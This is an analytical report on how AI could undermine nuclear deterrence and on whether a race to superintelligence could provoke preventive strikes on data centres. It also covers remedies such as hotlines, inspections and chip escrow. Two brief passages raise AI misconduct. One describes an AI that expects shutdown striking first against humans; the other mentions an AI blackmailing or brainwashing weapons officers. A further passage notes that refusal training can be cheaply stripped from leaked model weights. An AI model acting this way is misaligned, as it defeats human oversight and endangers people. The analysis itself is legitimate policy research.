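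Missile defence has to find and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch. AI could help predict the warheads' paths and distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, which the other side would try to conceal or falsify. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

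A state can also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks a state facing a near-perfect missile shield might even smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory and leave them there.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

A government cannot test a strike on all of an enemy's nuclear forces the way it can test a missile or a radar. Arlen could practise its cyberattack on a copy of Boria's command network, but the copy would leave out whatever Arlen's spies had missed.

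Fearon's central argument is that a disarming strike would need thousands of pieces of equipment and software to work together for the first time. AI could run simulations to estimate the probability of success, but nobody would have data from real attempts to check the estimate. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, let alone launch hundreds of warheads on that basis.

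Some information may also be unavailable to an AI. If a launcher's crew chooses its next hiding place by tossing a coin in private, even a very intelligent AI could not predict the result and would have to see the launcher move. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be an intractable problem for any computer. This is a weaker limit than missing information, because a problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in practice.

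Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. He adds that in such a world nuclear weapons might not be among the five most serious problems.

### Could AI progress outrun the countermeasures?

Countermeasures take time and money, and a large lead in AI might leave the defender short of both. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. The side in the lead could then afford projects that have always been too expensive, such as dense networks of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit.

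His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering a weapon with the cost of adding one. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a rival can defeat the defence by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage.

But that example needs costs to fall to a hundredth, and a fall to a tenth would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale's own evidence, the financial accounts of the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggests that even a tenth would be hard to reach. Research, development and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of their spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth,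 AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of what the companies spend on production and operations. Pimpale expects larger savings in military work, which involves more paperwork and staff with security clearances, and he thinks many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing.

A rival would also see thousands of satellites being launched and have years to respond. Winter-Levy worries more about an advance a rival could not see. If Arlen's AI suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals Arlen already collects, nothing visible would change. If Arlen could use the new method within six months and Boria needed two years to adapt after learning of it, Boria would be vulnerable for at least 18 months, and longer if it learned of the method late.

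Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their conclusion might not hold if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They still expect armed forces to take much longer to test a new system, train people to use it and change their plans. This delay is shortest when the attacker already owns the hardware and needs only better software. A sudden advance in AI would therefore threaten mobile launchers and command networks sooner than submarines. Satellites and hackers can already reach the launchers and networks, but an attacker probably could not follow submarines without new sensors.

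### A strike that is less than perfect

A government that expects to be attacked may have reason to strike first even if it cannot destroy every enemy launcher. Suppose Arlen can destroy 95 of Boria's 100 launchers. Boria would fire all 100 at Arlen if it struck first, but only the remaining five if Arlen did. If Arlen rates the loss from 100 launchers at 100 and the loss from five at 90, because even a few nuclear explosions are a catastrophe, it does better to strike only if it puts the chance of an attack by Boria above 90 per cent. If it rates the loss from five at 20, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

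Nuclear strategists disagree about which of these judgements is more realistic. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that once a few enemy weapons are certain to get through, destroying more of the enemy's arsenal achieves little and makes the enemy more nervous. The American government has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so it is worth being able to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. Winter-Levy thinks how much damage a country would accept is a political question that technology cannot settle.

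On the second view, AI could create a large first-strike advantage in a crisis long before it made a disarming strike possible. The danger would be greater if each side could destroy most of the other's weapons. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack in peacetime is unlikely, partly because few leaders would see enough to gain. He thinks the more likely danger is reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or early in a war.

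### When a state doubts its own forces

Mistaken beliefs about AI could be dangerous even if nuclear forces remained safe. Lohn and Edward Geist argued in a 2018 study for RAND that what adversaries believe AI can do could affect nuclear strategy as much as what it can do. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* has examined how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries will take in bringing AI into nuclear systems.

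Rivals are likely to misjudge each other's AI capabilities because they cannot count them as they count ships and warheads. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares the problem to the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. This uncertainty coincides with weaker arms control. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence system.

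Building more weapons is the least hasty response to doubt about whether a nuclear force would survive a first strike. If Arlen has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, expanding Boria's force from 100 launchers to 300 cuts the chance that none survives from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. Boria's leaders would not have to decide any faster, but the extra weapons would be expensive and might frighten Arlen into building more of its own.

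Boria could instead disperse the launchers it has. This protects them, but crews who drive faster and communicate less are more likely to have accidents. Dispersal in a crisis can also look like preparation for an attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that states will take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously if they fear for their weapons. Arlen might well react, then, to seeing launchers leave their bases.

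If Boria distrusts its command links, it may let junior commanders launch without an order from the capital. An attacker could then no longer prevent retaliation by cutting the common link, but more people could start a war by mistake. If ten commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch within ten years would be almost 10 per cent.

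Boria might also let a machine decide whether to launch. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. A government might therefore want automation to influence its enemy as well as to ensure retaliation. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover leaders who delegate that authority to human officers or who decide themselves to launch on warning of an attack.

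Launching on warning removes much of what an attacker could gain, because the attacker's missiles might hit empty silos. But it leaves the defender little time to discover that an alarm is false. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for checking and deciding at 15 to 30 minutes and argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect later, could reduce it to less than ten. In 1979, American officers took about six minutes to end an alert caused by a false alarm.

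Suppose Boria receives one false alarm a year that looks like a real attack. If its officers have 15 minutes and recognise 99 per cent of these alarms as false, the chance of a mistaken launch within ten years is about 10 per cent. If they have five minutes and recognise only 90 per cent, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. Arlen would then have a reason to shorten its own checks, as in Schelling's model of two warning systems.

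## Would a race to superintelligence provoke an attack?

A state whose nuclear forces are safe today may still fear a rival's AI project, if it believes that the finished system would leave it at the rival's mercy. The argument that this fear would lead to an attack has four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its rivals know this in advance.
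3. The leading state cannot bind itself to use the advantage with restraint.
4. The rivals therefore have reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

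Some evidence supports the second step. In January 2025, the Chinese army's newspaper published an article by two writers from China's National Defence University on how AGI might change war. An English version appeared on LessWrong as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The article shows that Chinese military thinkers are interested in AGI, but it is weak evidence that China's leaders expect the first owner of AGI to dominate everyone else.

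The third step is a commitment problem. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because international pressure would no longer work on it once it had won. Delaney suggests it could possibly train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. But the United States may not want to limit itself this way, and China would have to trust that the AI followed the rule. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that AGI might make binding agreements between countries easier. That would help only if it happened before one side had won.

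If the first three steps hold, the fourth follows from Powell's condition for preventive war, since the rivals would lose more power by waiting than fighting would destroy. Such an attack would be preventive because nobody in the argument expects the leading state to attack soon, although Katzke and Futerman call it "preemptive". Proof that the project was about to succeed would only strengthen this preventive motive.

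### How preemption grows out of prevention

Suppose Arlen expects to finish building a superintelligence within a year and has no plans to use it against Boria. Boria could sabotage the project with hackers and missiles, and Arlen could strike the hackers and missile bases first. Boria thinks there is an even chance that the project will make Arlen dominant. Peace is worth 40 to Boria if that happens and 100 if it doesn't, an average of 70. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

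| | Boria waits | Boria sabotages the project |
|---|---|---|
| Arlen waits | Arlen 100, Boria 70 | Arlen 40, Boria 60 |
| Arlen strikes the saboteurs | Arlen 70, Boria 20 | Arlen 50, Boria 30 |

This is an assurance game. Now suppose Boria's spies report a successful test, and Boria raises its estimate of the chance that Arlen will become dominant from 50 to 80 per cent. Waiting is then worth at most 52 to Boria, so it does better to sabotage the project preventively, whatever Arlen does.

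Arlen would still rather have peace, but it can predict what Boria will do. If Boria is going to sabotage the project, striking is worth 50 to Arlen and waiting only 40, so Arlen strikes. This is preemption, and it gives both sides a reason to hurry. If Boria plans its sabotage for next month, Arlen can get 70 by striking this week. Boria can foresee that, and it gets 60 if it acts before Arlen but only 20 if Arlen strikes first.

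Fear of a strike can also start the fighting before Boria is convinced that Arlen's project will succeed. When Boria puts the chance of Arlen's dominance at 50 per cent, it will sabotage the project only if it thinks Arlen is more likely than not to strike. At 60 per cent, Boria will do so if it sees at least a 29 per cent chance of a strike. Above 67 per cent, it will do so even if it expects no strike.

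Arlen's motive for preemption depends on whether striking first would stop the sabotage. That could be difficult because hackers can work from almost anywhere and Boria might keep its missiles on submarines. If Arlen's strike would do little to protect the project, striking while Boria sabotages might be worth 35 to Arlen instead of 50. Arlen would then do better to accept the sabotage, although Boria would still have its preventive motive.

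Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger between humans and an AI. People who fear that an AI will gain the upper hand may want to shut it down while they still can. An AI that expects this may act first, even if both sides would rather cooperate.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to win sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the AI's training, and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Because sabotage is fairly easy, no state can count on winning the race.

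A passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives two reasons why rivals would not wait. Their survival would be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, and the state itself would endanger them if it kept control of a sufficiently powerful one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state with missile submarines can wait when a warning is unclear, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's AI is finished. The risk of missing that chance encourages haste in a crisis.

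Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the case for MAIM into three claims and puts a rough probability on each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States will back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

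Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will restrain the United States. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China will attack and the United States will refuse to back down. That would not always mean war, because the United States might continue its work in better-protected data centres.

These are one researcher's judgements, and they affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. The United States is less likely to race openly if it expects to be attacked and then back down.

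Katzke and Futerman start from the same fear and conclude that racing invites war. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and then ask when a state could race without a serious risk of being attacked. They find only three cases:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But the argument for racing assumes that they do.
- It keeps the project secret. This is probably impossible for something so large.
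- Its rivals think they can win. But then the race is close, and the state may lose it.

Advocates of racing can increase the danger of an attack by announcing what they hope to gain. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which calls for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese or Russian leaders who took this seriously would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival.

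Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. This description follows from their assumption that states care most about survival. Two governments that wanted dominance for its own sake might each race even if the other held back, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Delaney allows that the United States might accept a higher risk of war to gain dominance.

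MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* attribute the same motive to the rival and differ mainly over the leading state's response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the leading state to hold back once it sees the threat. Katzke and Futerman think it will be safe only if all sides can check that nobody is building a superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A rival's AI project also looks harmless from the outside. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an AI project. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded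 fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### What the CNAS report proposes

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's summary and introduction argue that AGI would not automatically bring dominance and that its arrival may be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders. They also urge the government to hold an exercise on whether and how to intervene against a rival's project. They do not mention strikes, although headlines in September 2026 presented the report as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres.

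Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or hacking. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and notes that conventional weapons could destroy a data centre. A French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes therefore wants the United States to plan for strikes, but stops short of recommending them.

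The Chinese news site China.com quickly covered this planning in *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline begins "extremely reckless". One article is little evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, but public plans for preventive strikes could lead a government to expect them. In the example, Arlen strikes first if it thinks sabotage is more than 75 per cent likely, and seeing such plans published in Boria would raise its estimate.

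### Whether a rival can see the danger in time

The largest AI projects are hard to hide. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that developers can use more than 100,000 specialised chips to train a model, and that a single training run may soon need a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Delaney also expects Chinese spies to follow technical progress inside American projects, because security there is probably too weak to keep them out.

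Judging what a project has achieved is harder. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Participants had to decide whether to believe the programme's timetable and the technical claims of an American company, which was asking for government support and so had an obvious interest in being believed. Even if its spying were perfect, a government would still have to guess how an unprecedented technology would change the balance of power.

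The likelihood of an attack also depends on how fast AI improves. A rival may have no time to react if AI improves very suddenly, and there may never be a decisive lead to prevent if it improves slowly. According to Delaney, a rival would probably have both a reason to attack and time to do so if the improvement took between a few months and a few years.

A threat to attack also works best when both sides know what would trigger it. The trigger usually proposed is the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development, but Delaney thinks this change is too gradual to serve as a clear limit. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already have begun, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building new AI. If so, developers have already passed one version of the limit without provoking a war. The United States could keep adding computing power in steps too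 small to seem worth a war.

Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what would lead a member state to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia is probably more cautious than if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show the United States where the limit was before anyone fired a missile.

This answer explains why the leading state might slow down better than it explains why both sides would feel safe. If Arlen does not know what would provoke Boria, it cannot tell whether a small cyberattack is a warning or the start of a larger operation. Arlen may then prepare to strike Boria's forces, and those preparations may prompt Boria to act at once. Contributions to the volume by Kreps and colleagues consider whether the greatest danger lies in this uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself.

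### How much delay sabotage would buy

A preventive attack is pointless if the victim recovers before the attacker can benefit. Suppose a country doubles its stock of AI chips every year and an attack destroys half of them. If the factories keep to their schedule, the country will regain its old total in about seven months. Even if the attack destroys 90 per cent of the chips, recovery takes only about 11 months, because in a year the factories make as many chips as the country owned before the attack.

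These figures assume that the country can quickly find new buildings and electricity, so the real delay could be longer. But its researchers would still have their knowledge, and probably copies of their models. To stop the project for years, an attacker would have to keep attacking or also destroy the chip supply. Much of the United States' supply comes from Taiwan, so an attack on the factories there could start a much larger war.

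A rival only a few months behind may need to cause only a short delay to erase the lead. A rival years behind would have to attack repeatedly, and the leading state could use the time between attacks to move its work underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney points out that moving or spreading the work would take time and money. China might also hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which could make the United States afraid to use its own AI for military purposes.

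The attacks that would cause the longest delays are also the most dangerous. Delaney's list of options begins with cyberattacks and continues with unattributed damage to cables and power lines, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and small nuclear weapons. It ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could ruin electronics across the continental United States and set AI back by years. But they would black out much of the country, and the American government would be very unlikely to see them as a limited attack on AI.

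### Whether nuclear retaliation would deter an attack

An attacker would have to strike before superintelligence could weaken the victim's enemies, and so before it could protect the victim from nuclear war. But the victim would already have intact nuclear forces, so the attacker would face the full risk of retaliation. Delaney considers this a strong reason for China to hold back, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars.

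Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited. If China destroyed a data centre with conventional missiles, the United States would put its own cities at risk by answering with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that expected to lose its independence anyway might therefore gamble on a smaller response. Being able to attack without nuclear weapons could make a preventive strike more tempting.

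The more Boria fears Arlen's dominance, the greater the risk of nuclear war it will accept. In the earlier table, sabotage was worth 60 to Boria if Arlen did not strike. Suppose sabotage might lead to a nuclear war worth 0. If Boria puts the chance of Arlen's dominance at 80 per cent, it will sabotage the project only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 13 per cent. If Boria is certain that Arlen will become dominant, it will accept a risk of up to one in three.

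In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but the war had already begun, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that China or the United States would start a war by bombing the other's data centres.

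Cyberattacks are much more plausible than missile strikes because states already hack each other regularly without going to war. But a cyberattack that spoiled only one training run would achieve little. If repeated failures led the attacker to use missiles, it would risk the war it had been trying to avoid.

### Reasons to think the fear is overstated

Gradual progress would remove much of the motive for an attack. Rivals could keep up, and a slow shift in power would leave time for concessions, as in Powell's model. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who expect delays in procurement and production to limit the economic effects of even very intelligent AI.

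Copying could also keep any lead short. China might steal an American model or build a similar one soon after seeing what was possible, and a government that expects to catch up has less reason to bomb the leader. Aschenbrenner, who advocates racing, thinks China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories become much more secure. But Delaney notes that a stolen model may not close the gap if China has far fewer chips to run it on. Theft would also do less to ease tensions if the leading state learned to protect its models late in the race, when its lead mattered most.

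Even a large lead might not be decisive. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, suggests that nuclear arsenals may resist interference by AI partly because the weapons and their delivery systems are relatively unsophisticated. If a nuclear power could still retaliate, a rival with superintelligence might become much richer and more influential without being able to dictate terms. Delaney adds that a state with a decisive advantage might decide that crushing its rival was not worth it, although the rival could hardly rely on this beforehand.

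China's government may also not share the belief the argument rests on. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet seem determined to race for it. This makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but the doubts could disappear quickly if Chinese officials saw an American system begin to improve itself.

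A war over Taiwan could make an attack on AI projects much more likely. Delaney thinks strikes on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting. Neither government would then have to start a war to stop the other's project, and each would have more reason to expect an attack on its own. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen tension over the island and its chip factories, which would make such a war more likely.

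## Measures proposed to remove the reason to strike first

A government may want to strike first because it misjudges its rival, because moving first brings a real military advantage, or because it expects the rival to become too strong. Hotlines, inspections and disclosures about AI can correct a misjudgement. Well-protected weapons and networks leave an attacker with less to gain. Neither approach stops a stronger rival from abusing its power later, so other proposals try to make promises of restraint binding.

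### Hotlines, inspectors and disclosure

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can help when an alarm is false, for example because someone has accidentally fed a simulated attack into a warning system. But a government about to attack would also call to deny it, so a denial alone should not reassure anyone.

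Schelling had already suggested a solution to this problem in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay that *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005. He wanted the two governments to work out in advance who would contact whom in a crisis and what evidence each would need. Inspectors would have to be within a few hours' travel of any place they might need to inspect, because there might be no time to choose and train them after an alarm. Soviet observers could even wait at strategic points around the United States, ready to investigate and report home.

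Suppose Arlen thinks there is an even chance that Boria is about to attack, and Arlen's observers then report that Boria's bases are quiet. They would see quiet bases 90 per cent of the time if Boria were peaceful, and 20 per cent of the time if it were hiding preparations for an attack. Arlen's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 18 per cent, well below the 43 per cent at which striking first becomes the better choice.

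Information can also slow an arms race. Schelling imagines two sides that each feel safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If Arlen has 100 and Boria has 150, both are safe. But if Arlen knows only that Boria has between 100 and 300, it needs 50 more missiles to be sure it is safe, and Boria may respond by building more of its own. Boria would therefore gain by proving that it has only 150, if it could do so without showing Arlen where the missiles are.

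American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty during the 2010s. Rival states have no similar arrangement for AI projects, and one would be hard to design. A list of Arlen's data centres would help Boria judge Arlen's progress, but Boria could also use it to choose targets. Details of how Arlen trains its models would help Boria copy them.

Honest disclosure can also alarm a rival when the news is bad for that rival. In the earlier example of a race to superintelligence, Boria turned to sabotage after its spies reported a successful test, and it would have done the same if Arlen had published the result. Publishing only the failures would not help for long, because Boria would soon treat silence as a sign of success.

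New safeguards can themselves alarm rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider stricter oversight of secret American weapons programmes that use AI. Rivals might conclude from the new rules that the United States was close to having such weapons. Patell and Guest expect the rules to reassure rivals more than alarm them, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

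As the bargaining models showed, disclosure cannot help when a state does better by attacking no matter what its rival intends. Peace then depends on reducing what an attacker can gain.

### Weapons and data centres that survive a first strike

Schelling argued that even enemies who completely distrust each other share an interest in making surprise attack less rewarding. This might require more weapons and more spending, so he thought "disarmament" was the wrong word for it. He favoured forces that could wait out a crisis, survive an attack and then retaliate, but would be of little use for starting a war. A state can build such forces alone, but it gains more if its rival does the same, because a rival that seems ready for a surprise attack tempts the state to build a force that reacts quickly.

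Schelling also proposed that the two sides cooperate directly. They could build observation posts on each other's territory, in line with his earlier idea of helping a rival's defences. They could give up surveillance methods that would reveal missiles hidden on railways. They could also ban tests that would show how well their missiles worked against underground silos, since an attacker who cannot predict the result has less reason to strike. A modern equivalent might be a ban on practising AI tracking methods against a rival's submarines.

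Some of this cooperation needs no treaty. When Schelling wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, partly because each expected the other to resume testing if it did. He thought unwritten limits had to be simple to last, so a halt to all tests would hold better than limits on their size or altitude. A rule against hacking nuclear command networks would be just as simple, but a state can hide an intrusion much more easily than a large nuclear explosion.

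Schelling saw that safeguards could quickly become outdated. A satellite that gives a defender warning one year may help an attacker find targets the next. By the time two governments have agreed on what a satellite may carry, they may have new evidence that they were wrong to allow it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Under this approach, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

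If states can counter AI weapons, AGI is less likely to bring any of them dominance. When both sides have this ability, each has less to fear from the other's progress and so less motive for preventive war. Resilience makes sabotage less useful, so the leading state has less reason to strike possible saboteurs first. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker here, because a submarine protects a state's ability to retaliate, while a hardened data centre may protect a project that a rival state expects to end that rival's independence.

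Hardening an AI project against sabotage could provoke an attack before the work is finished. Suppose Boria sees a 70 per cent chance that Arlen's project will bring dominance, and will know in a year. Sabotage is worth 60 to Boria whether it acts now or later, Arlen's dominance is worth 40, and ordinary peace is worth 100. If Boria can still sabotage the project next year, waiting is worth 72, because Boria will do so only if it learns that dominance is coming. If sabotage will soon be impossible because Arlen is moving its data centres underground, waiting is worth 58, so Boria does better to act now. Arlen would be safer if it finished the work before its project looked threatening.

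Rideout is so far only a proposal. The nuclear measures that inspired it have been used for decades, but that experience does not show how a rival would react to a protected AI project.

### Promises not to sabotage and promises not to dominate

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes an alternative to deterrence by threat of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also be open about its policy and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Mazarr combines these measures with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for the AI industry and society. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium" and considers protection its most important part.

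A believable promise not to sabotage would ease the leading state's fear. In the earlier example, Arlen strikes first if it thinks sabotage is more than 75 per cent likely, so a pledge from Boria that lowered Arlen's estimate from 80 to 70 per cent would be enough to prevent the strike. The pledge would not ease Boria's own fear of being dominated, and if that fear grew, Boria would have a reason to break the pledge.

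Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that neither government faces a moment when it must act or lose everything. If AI advanced suddenly instead, such promises would be most likely to fail when they were most needed.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by contrast, treats a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and the threat of sabotage as self-defence that helps preserve a balance of power. If that is right, a promise not to sabotage would remove an important restraint on the leading state. Neither the United States nor China has made such a promise.

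Patell and Guest start from the weaker side's fear and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. One difficulty is that the gains from dominance might make any penalty that seems large today look trivial. Another is that a country's leaders may change, or may want different things once such power is within reach.

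Their formal model shows why a gesture of goodwill is not enough, even when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose Arlen would lose 30 in a preventive war, and dominating Boria would be worth 80 to an aggressive Arlen and nothing to a peaceful one. Either kind of Arlen would give up 10 to make a gesture that prevented the war, so Boria learns nothing from it. A penalty that Arlen suffers only if it breaks its promise can work, but it has to be at least 80. Anger at home or abroad is unlikely to do that much damage, because voters may not mind a broken promise to an enemy, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that has become so strong.

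But Arlen may not need to reassure Boria completely. Suppose Boria is 80 per cent sure that Arlen will gain the power to dominate it. If Boria expects Arlen to use that power, waiting is worth 52, less than the 60 it gets from sabotage. But if Boria sees a one in four chance that Arlen would leave it alone, waiting is worth 64, so it waits. So a promise can prevent a war even if Boria thinks Arlen will probably break it. Patell and Guest add that the promise may only have to hold until the rival catches up.

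### What a rival could check

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how they want an AI to behave.
- Engineers could build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in or around AI chips that would keep AI systems from having certain dangerous capabilities.
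- The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and limit who may use models without the usual restrictions.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, and narrow the exceptions that let presidents delay reports on covert action.

The table compares what Boria could learn about each measure if Arlen adopted it.

| Measure | What Boria could check | What would remain uncertain |
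|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | The published text and the behaviour of public models | Whether Arlen has a secret model without the rule |
| Hardware guarantees | With inspections, whether known chips have the mechanism | Whether Arlen has other chips |
| Officials and internal rules | Public appointments and published rules | How officials would behave with far more power |
| War powers law | The text of the law | Whether a president would obey it or find an exception |

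The secret model is a serious problem because anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse requests. Hardware guarantees might be harder to remove but may take several years to develop. Even an AI that could not design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to them.

A country's laws are public, but rivals may not be able to rely on them to prevent a first strike. One earlier American bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week. A first strike with AI weapons might fall outside that definition because it could end sooner and involve no soldiers. Congress did not pass that bill or the similar ones that Patell and Guest cite.

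### Chips held in another country

Patell and Guest also describe more speculative commitments. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. With AI chips, it could work like this:

1. Arlen moves many of its chips to Cerana, an invented neutral country that it does not control.
2. Arlen keeps using the chips over a network, so it can leave them there indefinitely. If it were due to get them back on a fixed date, it could simply wait until then and attack.
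3. Boria's inspectors count the chips and check that Cerana could destroy them.
4. If Arlen attacks Boria, Cerana seizes or destroys the chips.

Suppose the chips are worth 100 to Arlen, dominating Boria is worth 60, and there is an 80 per cent chance that Cerana would act in time. By attacking, Arlen would lose 80 on average to gain 60, so it would keep its promise. If AI progress raised the value of dominance to 150, even the certain loss of the chips would not deter Arlen, and it would have to hand over more.

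Boria could count the chips in Cerana, but it could not easily rule out a secret data centre in Arlen. Arlen could also copy a trained model's files from Cerana and run the model at home. Boria would have to judge whether Cerana would dare to act against a much stronger country. Arlen might try to seize the site, although it would then have to attack two places at once.

The site could also become a target, since one raid might destroy much of Arlen's computing power. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today. They present escrow as an option for a time when the danger of preventive war seems much greater.

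Two other ideas would build a commitment not to strike first into the weapons or infrastructure. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only after detecting an enemy attack, so they could not start a war. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because a rival would still fear the ordinary weapons. Alternatively, an automatic system could shut down some of a state's AI or weapons if that state struck first. Both ideas require a machine to recognise who started a war, and each side has a reason to deceive it.

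A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over a certain country, would be easier to agree on because the missile would only need to determine its location. But Arlen would still have to prove that it had not removed the limit or built other missiles without it.

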